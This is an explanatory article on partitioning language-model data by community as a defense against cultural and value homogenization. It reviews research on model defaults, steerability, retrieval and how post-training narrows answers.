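# Partitioning data by community as a defense against value homogenization in AI

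## What does it mean to partition a model's data by community?

Partitioning data by community is a proposed way to keep artificial intelligence from giving everybody the same answers. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from vast amounts of text, and people with very different customs now put their questions to the same few models. Under a partition, a system that serves one community uses only that community's texts. Proponents hope this will preserve local customs that the technology might otherwise blend together. Much depends on whether the partition applies to the texts used to train the model or to the texts it looks up when answering.

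Customs differ on whether a birthday host should open a present as soon as a guest hands it over. Indonesians do not open gifts on receiving them, according to *Indonesian Culture*, an entry in Cultural Atlas, an online guide to national customs. Americans tend to open gifts in front of the giver, either right away or later with other presents, according to Evason's *American Culture* in the same guide. A host in Jakarta and a host in Chicago may both ask the same model whether to open a present now. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) included the Indonesian case among 9,261 test scenarios from 75 countries and found that, when the prompt named no country, three models behaved much as if it had named the United States.

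The host in Jakarta could mention Jakarta to the model. A partition goes further by supplying the model with Indonesian writing and preventing it from looking up anything else.

### From training text to an answer

Developers build a language model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large corpus, and it stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the process in unusual detail for a family of six open models. The largest trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. Multilingual data made up roughly 7% of the mixture and covered 17 languages. The team had 16 billion tokens ready for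 Indonesian, Turkish and Persian together, against 753 billion for French. These figures give some idea of how little of a model's training may come from one community's own texts, though a language is not the same as a community, and plenty of writing about Indonesia is in English.

Post-training follows and shapes how the model answers users. The K2 Team rewarded its largest model for successful behavior in areas such as search and tool use, then trained it on demonstrations. Many developers also train on people's judgments of which answer is better. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) criticize this method in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* for fitting the model to an average preference and treating disagreement as noise. Both stages end before anyone uses the model. Every community then receives the same weights, and in that sense it is a shared model.

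Users can still change the prompt, the text that the model reads when it answers. A prompt affects one conversation and doesn't change the model's weights. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fills the prompt automatically. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a review of the field (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes RAG as coupling a frozen model with an outside corpus that its owners can update.

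Suppose a community in Jakarta has an archive of newspaper columns and forum posts. An engineer first splits the documents into passages, often of a fixed length and with some overlap, so that a thought cut off at the end of one passage may appear whole in the next. The engineer then indexes the passages with an embedding model, which turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. All this happens in advance. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and retrieves the nearest passages. It inserts them into the prompt beside the question, and the model writes an answer.

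Matching by meaning matters for customs because people rarely describe them in the same words as the person asking. The developers of a chatbot for the Islam West Africa Collection (IWAC) give the example of connecting "hajj" with "pilgrimage". Similarly, a system can match a question about a "present" to a column about "gifts". Many systems also match exact words, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an index that stores representations for both kinds of matching.

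A community-only index is a document store that holds only one community's texts, so no American etiquette column can appear in the Jakarta host's prompt, however well it matches the question. But the model's weights do not change, so they retain whatever it learned about presents from American text. Kim (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, presents RAG as an alternative to relying solely on parametric knowledge, and "solely" matters because retrieved text adds to what is in the weights without replacing it. The embedding model usually comes from outside the community too, so outside text also influences which local passages count as relevant.

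There is a further gap in newer systems, where the model itself determines during a task whether to search at all. Tang and colleagues describe one method that asks the model whether it already has the answer and retrieves only if it does not. They add that models are poor judges of the limits of their own knowledge. For a question about a rare disease this may cost some accuracy. For the gift question it could defeat the partition, since a model trained mostly on American habits has a fluent answer ready and might never open the index. (Readers of that literature should also know that in GraphRAG, a Microsoft method, "communities" are clusters in a graph of linked facts and have nothing to do with groups of people.)

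CultureQ, a platform that a New Zealand-based Indigenous technology company runs for Māori, Tongan and other communities, is close to a community-only index. Amazon's announcement *Kiwa Digital releases new experiences powered by AWS* says the system interprets a spoken or typed question, maps it to cultural material that the community has approved, and generates a response with its sources attached. Amazon reports active or pilot projects in six Indigenous communities. The communities control the archive, but the software that writes the responses runs on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting general-purpose models.

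### Where the boundary can go

An index is the easiest place to partition data, because it requires no training and an editor can add or withdraw a document in an afternoon. The alternatives change more of the model and take progressively more work.

One method is to let the community's texts change a few of the weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that an engineer trains on those texts while the original model stays fixed, usually with a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). An expert module is larger than an adapter. Some models contain several parallel blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses this structure to let the owners of private data contribute to a model without handing the data over. Each owner takes a copy of a public model, freezes it, trains one new expert beside it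 on the private texts, and shares only the trained module. The operator can later remove any module, which also removes the influence of that owner's data.

This does partition the weights, but only partly. All the experts share the same attention layers, the parts of the network that relate words to one another, and the public model remains one of the experts. *FlexMoRE* (2026), a later design of the same kind, contrasts this approach with LoRA, where all the adapters sit within one shared backbone. The seven restricted datasets that Shi and colleagues used were kinds of text, such as news, code and Reddit posts, rather than the data of particular communities, so their work shows how to build such a partition but not what would happen to customs inside it.

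A community can also have a whole model to itself, although that model may not be fully separate from the others. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) made six community models by using LoRA to adapt the same finished model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. When a user asks for a certain perspective, each community model writes a comment, and a larger general model picks the most fitting one and composes the reply from it. The communities therefore share both the model they started from and the model that writes the reply.

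Only partitioning the pretraining corpus keeps outside text out of the weights entirely. That means training a model from scratch on one community's writing, and the obstacle is the amount of text. The K2 Team's 16 billion tokens of Indonesian, Turkish and Persian are about a thousandth of what its largest model trained on. Those tokens came from the best tenth of a larger web collection, so more text exists, but ten times as much would still be only about 1% of that model's training data. The community would also need to do its own post-training, because borrowing that stage would bring back outside preferences.

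The position paper *Model Plurality* groups opportunities for building difference into AI under data, architecture, training method and ecosystem. Partitioning by community is a decision about both data and architecture, because where the partition sits in the architecture determines how much the shared model still contributes.

### Facts, norms and values

Early work on retrieval focused on facts. Tang and colleagues mention a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news as things a model cannot have learned in training. If a current catalogue contradicts the model's memory of a price, the memory is out of date. Researchers call a conflict between the prompt and the knowledge stored in a model's parameters a context-memory conflict. When the conflict is about facts, there is usually a right way to resolve it.

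A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a given situation, and conflicts over norms differ from conflicts over facts. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers, which someone can verify conclusively or nearly everyone accepts, from reasonable ones, which inconclusive evidence supports or a large part of the population accepts. "Open it now" and "put it aside" are both reasonable. When an Indonesian column contradicts what a model learned from American text, each is right about a different place. The system has to determine whose expectation applies, which it cannot do by checking the facts.

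The line between describing a norm and giving advice that follows it does blur. "Indonesians usually put a gift aside" is a factual claim that a survey could test, while "put the gift aside" is advice that follows the norm. A model that gets the claim right may not give the matching advice. Arif and colleagues found that models pick the documented behavior from two options more often than they recommend it when writing freely.

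Values are more general than norms. A value is a priority, such as harmony or autonomy, that many norms may express. In a scenario from Thailand in the same test set, a colleague's project plan contains errors. The value is that avoiding harm or offense to others is important, the norm is that people avoid direct criticism, and the resulting advice is to point out the errors indirectly. Arif and colleagues observe that the value conveys what matters in the situation but not what to do. In the gift case, Evason notes that Americans expect the receiver to praise a gift whatever it cost, so the American who unwraps it and the Indonesian who sets it aside may well be showing the same regard for the guest. A corpus of sermons and charters could state a community's values at length without mentioning gifts, and the model would have to get the norm for receiving them from other data.

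The model would probably fill the gap with its default, the answer it gives when the prompt names no community or perspective. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure a model's default. The researchers asked people in five regions of India about everyday practices, such as the most common gift for new parents. Northerners said jewelry, southerners said bangles, and people in the east and west said clothes. The researchers then asked models questions like this without naming a region, offered the regional answers as options, and counted how often the models chose each region's answer. A model with no regional default would choose each region's answer about a fifth of the time.

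Steerability is a separate property, which is how faithfully a model takes on a perspective that its prompt specifies. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) stress that the test is whether the output is faithful to the stated condition, not simply whether it changes. A model with a thoroughly American default might still steer well, in which case the host in Jakarta only has to supply the right context. A community-only index steers a model in this way, since it acts through the prompt. Whether the index fails depends on how much of the American default remains once the Indonesian passages are in the prompt, so the default alone doesn't prove that it will.

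### Fidelity and separation

Communities are seldom unanimous, so the natural target is the rate at which members give each answer. Wu and Bodhwani require the model to roughly match that rate for a given question and group. Fidelity then measures how closely a model's answers match those of the community it serves. Separation measures how far apart its answers for two communities are, compared with how far apart the communities' own answers are.

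A toy model with invented numbers shows how the two behave. Let 90% of hosts in an American community open gifts at once, and 20% in an Indonesian one. Let the shared model recommend opening at once 80% of the time when nobody names a community. Each community's texts then pull the answer toward the local rate with some weight w between 0 and 1:

answer rate = w × community rate + (1 − w) × default

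When w is 0.9, the American answer rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.89, and the same formula gives an Indonesian rate of 0.26.

| Weight of the community's texts (w) | Answer rate for Americans (true rate 0.9) | Answer rate for Indonesians (true rate 0.2) | Gap (true gap 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

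The default cancels out of the gap, which shrinks from 0.7 to 0.7w, so separation as a share of the real distance is w. The loss of fidelity is uneven because each community's error is (1 − w) times its distance from the default. At w = 0.3, the model is off by 0.07 for the Americans and by 0.42 for the Indonesians, and more than half the time it advises the Indonesians to open the present on the spot.

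Neither measurement can replace the other. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case in which two groups of equal size prefer an option at rates of 0.8 and 0.2, and a model swaps the rates. The size of the gap and the average over both groups are still correct, but each group gets the other's opinion. Partitioning can also lead a model to exaggerate the difference between groups. If the model told every American to open the gift and every Indonesian to wait, the gap would be 1.0, while the real one is 0.7.

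Real systems will not have a single w. The weight presumably changes with the question, with how plainly the passages state the norm, and with whether retrieval finds a relevant passage at all. Still, the toy model carries a warning about how to test a partition. An experimenter who measures the default and knows the community's true rate can solve for the weight:

w = (answer rate − default) ÷ (community rate − default)

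For the American hosts the divisor is only 0.1, so an error of 0.03 in the measured answer rate moves the estimate of w by 0.3. For the Indonesian hosts the same error moves it by 0.05. The answers for the American hosts also look fairly accurate even at w = 0, when the community's texts have no effect. A test therefore needs communities whose customs differ greatly from the default.

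## Do language models flatten differences between communities?

Language models flatten differences between communities on some questions, especially the moral ones on which countries disagree most, and much less on others. The answer also depends on what "flatten" means. People often merge three claims: that models give everyone similar answers, that those answers are closer to some populations' views than to others', and that people who use the models become more alike.

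Any of these claims could be true without the others. In the toy model, the two communities' rates for opening gifts at once are 20% and 90%. A language model that recommended doing so 55% of the time to everyone would treat the communities identically and be equally wrong about both. Another might vary its advice widely from country to country and get it right only for Americans. The first claim is about separation and the second is about fidelity. The third is about people, so no test of a model's answers can establish it.

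### How similar are the answers?

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) compared 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India with 21 language models. The study also produced Community Alignment, a public dataset of people's preferences between model responses. The researchers, most of them at Meta, chose 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel tips, and prepared three responses to each that expressed different values. Most of these sets varied along one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the second from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put personal autonomy first.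 In the researchers' example, a user is struggling with a loss, and one response might invoke the user's faith while another might observe that healing takes time.

Each participant saw 20 of the requests and picked a favorite from four responses: one from each end of a dimension, a balanced one, and an ordinary response from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers scored the choices from 0 (traditional or survival) to 1 (secular or self-expressive) and averaged them for each person, leaving out the Llama choices. The averages clustered around the middle, but every country had a substantial share of people in each of the four quadrants. The models then responded to the same requests, and GPT-4o judged where each response fell relative to the balanced one. GPT-4o was right 80% to 91% of the time on the prepared responses, whose values the researchers already knew. In English, all 21 models fell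 almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive quadrant.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that the models' scores align with only 41% of people's. They took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. This count is generous because it includes people who scored higher than any model. The results probably somewhat exaggerate how much more people's scores vary than models' scores. If the requests divided evenly, a person's score averages about seven choices per dimension and a model's averages about 21, so chance spreads people's scores more widely. But chance does not explain why every model scores toward the high end of both dimensions.

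Ignorance of other values doesn't seem to explain it either. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, an average of only 15% of the sets included a response expressing traditional values. When they asked for four responses that represent diverse values, 60% did. For survival values, the share rose from 30% to 53%. The models can evidently express these values but don't by default. That is encouraging for any method that works through the prompt, including a community-only index.

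Still, every country in the study contained people of every kind, so the result reflects lost variety within countries as much as lost differences between them. A researcher can isolate the differences between communities only by asking the same model the same question on behalf of each one.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) compared how much answers to 63 survey questions vary between 11 countries, both for people and for ten models from American, European and Chinese developers. The researchers prompted the models in three ways: in the country's main language, asking for the perspective of a human; in English, asking for the perspective of someone from a named culture, such as an Iranian person; and in the main language with the culture named. For each question, they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the country averages divided by their mean.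 Over the 39 questions from the World Values Survey, the coefficient averaged 0.21 for people. For the models, it averaged 0.16 when only the language changed, 0.18 when only the named culture changed, and 0.20 when both did. By this measure, the models flatten differences between countries only slightly.

The averages are misleading, however, because the models shrink some of the largest real differences and add others that people do not have, and these errors partly cancel. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the coefficient was 0.59 for people, while for the models it was 0.10 when only the language changed and never more than 0.29. On abortion, it was 0.45 for people and between 0.07 and 0.18 for the models. But on the importance of knowing about science in daily life, the models varied about twice as much as people did when the language changed (0.42 against 0.22).

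Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, found a similar unevenness in GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. They had it rate how justifiable certain actions are on a scale from 1 to 10, using 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. They asked each question ten times in each language the surveys used, then measured the distance between the answers for every pair of countries, first for people and then for the model.

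The model's answers placed WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) closer to the rest of the world than people's own answers did. Distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. The convergence came mainly from questions about personal life, such as abortion, divorce and casual sex, on which the model's answers clustered around the range typical of WEIRD countries. Its answers condemned tax cheating and bribery almost equally in every language. On political violence, which people nearly everywhere reject, the model's answers differed more between countries than people's did.

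Language was the model's only clue to the country in this experiment. Argentina, Colombia and Mexico all ran their surveys in Spanish, so the model had a single set of answers for all three. The same would happen to any two communities that share a language, unless the prompt contained something else to distinguish them, which a community-only index could supply.

### Which populations do the answers match?

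Vicario and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini matched people best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They are less clear about the direction of its errors elsewhere. In their results section, they describe the model as stricter on personal morality than people outside the WEIRD countries, but in their discussion they imply that it is more permissive. They consistently report that the model's responses cluster around WEIRD values.

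*LLMs and Cultural Values* correlated the models' answers with the average answers of people in each country, using 23 questions on which countries differed enough to compare. A correlation near 1 means that the models rate things high and low in the same pattern as people do, and one near 0 means that the patterns are unrelated. A uniform shift doesn't affect the correlation, so a model that was more permissive than Iranians by the same amount on every question could still score 1.

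| Country that the prompt aimed at | Local language, no culture named | Local language, culture named | English, culture named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| United States | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Japan | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| China | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Egypt | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Russia | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| India | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Naming the culture usually helps, but it does not come close to closing the gap. The worst result for the Netherlands is far above the best one for China. (For the United States, the last two columns come from the same English prompt, so a difference of 0.01 is presumably chance.)

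India is the most striking case. When the researchers asked in English for the perspective of an Indian person, the models' answers had a correlation of 0.20 with those of Indians and 0.72 with those of Americans. Asking for an Arab perspective produced a better match with Indians, at 0.57. (An average for all of India is a crude target, though, given the regional differences that Madhusudan and colleagues found.)

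The models match Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan well under nearly every prompt. This fits Arif and colleagues' finding that models treat an unnamed country much like the United States. It doesn't prove that the default is specifically American, because people in these four countries gave similar answers to the 23 questions, and a model that resembles one country will tend to resemble all four. The Chinese models in the study leaned the same way as the American ones, so a community can't count on avoiding this lean by choosing a developer from another part of the world.

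Prompting in the local language is the simplest remedy, and it helps a little. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Hindi prompts raised the correlation with Indian respondents by 0.17 over the average for prompts in other languages. This was the largest gain for any language, but the correlation was still only 0.25. Russian prompts lowered the match with Russians by 0.10. Zhang and colleagues found that models leaned less toward secular and self-expressive values in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and that some shifted toward traditional and survival values in Hindi. Their models wrote free responses to everyday requests, while those in *LLMs and Cultural Values* picked numbers on a scale, so the lean toward secular and self-expressive values is not just an artifact of survey questions.

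Answers that differ between communities can also be caricatures. When asked for a Dutch person's ideal job, Google's Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories. Llama, replying as a Russian, began several answers by calling the questioner "Comrade". Few Dutch or Russian people would recognize themselves in these answers.

### Are newer models more varied?

These surveys used models that their developers have since replaced. If each generation gave more varied answers than the last, the problem might fade without partitioning the data. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) looked for such a trend in 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. They measured what they call epistemic diversity, the variety of claims about the world in a model's answers.

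They chose 155 topics. Thirty were general, such as nuclear weapons, and the other 125 were mostly historical events and public figures from 12 countries. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests about each topic, such as a request for an essay. Another model split the answers into separate claims, 70 million in all, and the researchers used software to group the claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated the Hill-Shannon diversity, a measure that ecologists use to count species:

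D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. If a model makes four different claims about the Berlin Wall equally often, D is 4. If one claim accounts for 85% of the total and the other three for 5% each, D falls to about 1.8. All four claims still appear, but a reader sees about as much variety as two equally common claims would provide. By this measure, a model with twice the score is twice as diverse.

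A more complete sample contains more rare claims, which complicates the comparison. Wright and colleagues estimated each sample's completeness from how many claims appeared only once or twice, then cut the samples down to equal completeness.

Diversity rose from one generation to the next in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen, with the largest jumps in two recent models, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. That counts against the idea that models are becoming steadily more uniform. But no model was as diverse as an ordinary web search. The top 40 Google results for each topic had an average diversity score of 3,110, against 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. Search's real lead is probably larger, since its sample was often too incomplete to compare fairly with the others. Large models were less diverse than small ones, and the researchers suspect this is because large models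 memorize more.

RAG, which gave the same models passages from the top 20 search results, improved the average score by about 657, or 70%, from about 940 without it. The researchers also varied which relevant passages a model received each time, so part of the gain may come from that variation.

Topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China benefited more than the others. Across the 12 countries and the general topics, the gain had a correlation of 0.73 with the diversity of the search results. Wright and colleagues ran their searches from the United States, which may have left them with thinner material on some countries. For partitioning, these results suggest that the contents of the document store affect the output, and that a community with a limited archive would gain less.

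A model can get a higher score by making more varied claims about a country and still describe it largely as English-language sources do. The researchers turned RAG off and compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five countries, the claims matched the English articles significantly more, and for none did they match the local ones more. The prompts were all in English, so the result may not hold for someone who asks in Japanese or Russian.

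For the same reason, this measure would be a poor test of a community-only index. An archive of Indonesian columns contains fewer distinct claims than the open web, so a model that followed it closely might score lower while serving the host in Jakarta better. Two communities could also each score high while receiving the same 2,000 claims, with no difference between them. Wright and colleagues' topics are mostly historical, so their results may not apply to norms.

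### Do people become more alike?

None of this evidence shows that people change. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) argues that they do. It is an opinion article, but it gathers results from several experiments.

In one group of experiments, people wrote about social media with help from a model built to favor one side. They tended to argue for that side, and in a survey afterward their own opinions had moved toward it. This shows that a writing assistant can influence its users, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary assistants make people more alike, because the experimenters slanted the model deliberately.

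In other experiments, participants who used ChatGPT for creative work produced more ideas, in more detail, but their ideas were more similar to other participants' ideas. Sourati and colleagues also write that when models polish Reddit posts, news articles, academic abstracts and personal essays, the texts become more uniform in complexity. It also becomes harder to predict the author's politics, personality, gender or age from them. The polishing changes the text but may not change how the author thinks.

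These studies concern similarity between individuals. Only one of the experiments the group discusses bears directly on differences between communities. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), an earlier version of the article, describes work by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, who had Indian participants write about cultural topics such as food. With a model's suggestions, the Indian participants' essays became more like those of American participants. The essays lost distinctive vocabulary and references to rituals and shared symbols, and gave more generic or Westernized accounts instead.

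This matters for a partition because a community's archive is made of what its members write. If they write with a model that other communities also use, its tendencies can enter the archive even though every author is local. Sourati and colleagues describe a wider loop in which people absorb a model's tendencies and their writing then trains later models. Studying the long-run effects of that loop calls for formal models as well as experiments.

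They do not treat all convergence as harmful. A standard language can make coordination easier and may reduce bias against people who speak a nonstandard dialect. They also list as an open problem the lack of studies that follow people over time. Without such studies, it is hard to know whether the Indian participants would keep writing in a more American way after they stopped using the assistant.

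## Does the common default come from pretraining or from later training?

Pretraining seems to set the direction in which models lean, but post-training concentrates a model's answers on one view and can also make the model respond less to its prompt. People who doubt that a community-only index can work usually blame pretraining, arguing that the weights already hold an enormous amount of other people's writing before the index supplies its few passages. This argument leaves out post-training, some of which a community can redo or repair if it has access to the model's weights. Hardly any community can afford to repeat pretraining.

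Pretraining may not be the whole cause of the common default, since Zhang and colleagues' models expressed traditional values far more often when asked for a range of values.

### What a model has before post-training

A base model is one that has had only pretraining. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared three base models with their training data. They sampled about 1.4 million English documents and used other language models to classify their political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. They then scored each dataset and each model on its support for eight policies, such as restricting migration.

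One of the models, Olmo 3, also has public data and checkpoints for its later stages. Its base version already leaned the same way as its finished version. Across the eight policies, the base model's scores correlated at 0.91 with those of the data from the last part of its pretraining. After the first stage of post-training, the correlation between model and data was only slightly higher, at 0.96. The pretraining datasets for the three models also closely resembled one another, although the researchers had chosen models whose data did not overlap. This resemblance may partly explain why models from different developers share a default.

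Eight policies is a small sample, however, and a correlation doesn't measure how strong a lean is. The post-training data leaned further left than the pretraining data. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about six to one in the first post-training dataset, compared with less than two to one in Olmo 3's pretraining data. The base model leaned the same way as the post-trained model, but less strongly, and its answers were less consistent.

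Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this more directly in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained each of two pretrained models on each of two sets of example instructions and answers, then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared their later training data. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained. This is good evidence that pretraining can have lasting effects, but the study measured cognitive biases rather than norms, and its controlled experiment did not include training on preferences.

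Two comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions bear more directly on norms and values. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internals of 14 models and found that a structure matching human moral categories emerges in pretraining. Post-training altered parts of this structure in ways that varied by model family. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether models favor a cultural norm or a person's own preference. Post-training moved Llama toward personal preference and DeepSeek and Mistral toward the norm. If post-training alone had produced the common default, it would probably have moved all of these models in the same direction.

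### How reward optimization narrows answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use a standard formula for the best possible balance between the two:

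trained probability ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 1. "Base" means whatever model the training starts from, and β measures the pressure of the training: the higher it is, the weaker the penalty for moving away from that model. With only two possible answers, the formula becomes a statement about odds:

trained odds = base odds × exp(β × reward gap)

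Suppose a base model recommends opening a gift at once half the time and waiting half the time, and raters slightly prefer the first answer, so its reward is higher by 0.1. At β = 10, training multiplies the odds of that answer by e, or about 2.7, and the model gives it 73% of the time. At β = 50, the same preference multiplies the odds by about 148, and the model gives that answer 99.3% of the time.

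The base model's own lean matters too, but less and less as β rises:

| Base model recommends opening | After training at β = 10 | After training at β = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 40% | 97.4% |
| 50% of the time | 73% | 99.3% |
| 80% of the time | 92% | 99.8% |

At β = 10, a base model that favored waiting still favors it after training. At β = 50, all three models give nearly the same advice, so someone who saw only the finished models could not tell what pretraining had contributed. The exception is a custom to which the base model gives zero probability, which stays at zero because the reward multiplies the base model's probabilities.

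Other methods have a similar effect. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same balance without a separate reward model. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate demonstrations, is more extreme. If every demonstration gives the same answer to a question, a model that imitates them perfectly will give that answer every time.

The formula describes an ideal end point for one prompt at a time. A question with Indonesian passages attached is a different prompt, and a reward model might well favor waiting there. So the formula explains why defaults become narrow, but it would take an experiment to show whether a model will stop responding to context.

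### Training a model toward one side

Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students reviewed them. The questions cover psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of culture: acceptance of unequal authority, individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, competitive achievement, long-term orientation and indulgence. One question is whether a traveler should plan the whole schedule beforehand or decide along the way.

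The researchers took three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4) and used supervised fine-tuning to train one copy of each toward each end of each dimension. That made 12 copies per model. They held back every question about work or family, and a third of the others, for testing. On each test question they measured three things:

- **Default:** which of the two answers the model favors on its own.
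- **Steerability:** whether the model gives the matching answer when the prompt describes one side and insists on it. The model has to succeed for both sides.
- **Recognition:** whether the model can identify which answer matches a description, again for both sides.

The figures for Llama-3.1, averaged over its 12 copies, show a near-total loss of steerability and then a recovery after a further round of training:

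| Llama-3.1 on held-out questions | Default on the trained side | Steerability | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After training toward one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

(The first default is 50% by construction, since for every copy trained toward one side there is another trained toward the opposite side.)

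The results were almost the same for work and family, which the training had not covered, so the models had learned a general leaning, not just answers to particular questions. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 changed in the same direction.

The damage was milder when Llama-3.1 answered in its own words. A judge model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 fully takes the requested side. When the prompt asked for the side opposed to the training, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The answers still favored the requested side on average, even though the same model almost always picked the wrong option in multiple-choice questions. This is somewhat encouraging for the host in Jakarta, who wants open-ended advice.

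Dierking and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1 with RLHF at different values of β. The models favored the trained side on 52% of questions at β = 5 and on 90% at β = 50. Under weak pressure (low β), they mostly stayed on whichever side they had favored at the start, as the formula predicts. Steerability on multiple-choice questions fell faster at higher β. In free-form answers, however, the models trained under the weakest pressure ended up among the least steerable.

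They then made the raters disagree by reversing some of the preferences. With a quarter of the preferences reversed, the models under the strongest pressure still favored the majority's side on 93% of questions, about the same as with unanimous raters (92%). The reward model had learned to score the majority's answer higher almost every time. With 45% reversed, the figure fell to 70%. A community that makes up a quarter of the raters could therefore have almost no effect on the default.

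### Failing to recognize a view, or declining to express it

A model that doesn't follow a requested perspective may be unable to identify the answer that perspective calls for, or it may identify that answer but give a different one. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. Clearer passages in an index might help with the first but probably not the second.

When steering failed on CDEval, recognition had usually failed too. On a smaller set of questions, the model recognized the right answer but did not give it. The researchers then trained the one-sided copies of Llama-3.1 only to match answers to descriptions, for both sides. This restored both recognition and steerability but left the default mostly where the earlier training had put it. A model can evidently have a strong default and still be highly steerable.

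"Can't" may be too strong, though. The repair took few updates and carried over to topics outside the training. This and the models' free-form answers suggest that they still had the opposing view but had lost access to it. The researchers acknowledge that the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so practice on one may simply have helped with the other. The repair also had side effects. One copy's default fell to 35%, and another gave valid free-form answers only 21% of the time.

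Recognition and steerability were also less closely linked in a second experiment, which used survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. Before training, the model recognized both groups' positions on only 13% of questions but could follow both on 46%. After training toward one group, recognition rose to 33% while steerability fell to 31%. Since the two can move in opposite directions, failure to recognize a view can't fully explain failure to follow it. Recognition training still helped, raising steerability to 66%.

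The main limitation of this work is that nobody deploys a model trained on one side of one value. Real post-training combines many objectives, and Dierking and colleagues do not claim that their setup represents deployed models. They also ran each configuration only once, and at least one of their starting models, GPT-4.1 mini, had already been post-trained. They show that post-training can destroy steerability, but not how much of it any particular commercial model has lost.

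### Comparing released models

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) studied pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of released models, namely Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Using released models is more realistic but less controlled, because the two versions differ in everything the developer did after pretraining.

In-context steerability, as they define it, is narrower than ordinary instruction-following because the model has to use new information in the prompt to override what it would otherwise predict. For example, they showed a model one person's answers to some World Values Survey questions and tested whether it could predict that person's answer to another. They assembled more than 90 tasks, many of this kind, from over 40 sources.

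The instruction-tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train for. On eight ordinary tests of ability, instruction tuning helped in 8 of 24 comparisons and hurt in 2. So these models could still learn from examples, but they had trouble when the examples had to change their default predictions, as a community-only index requires.

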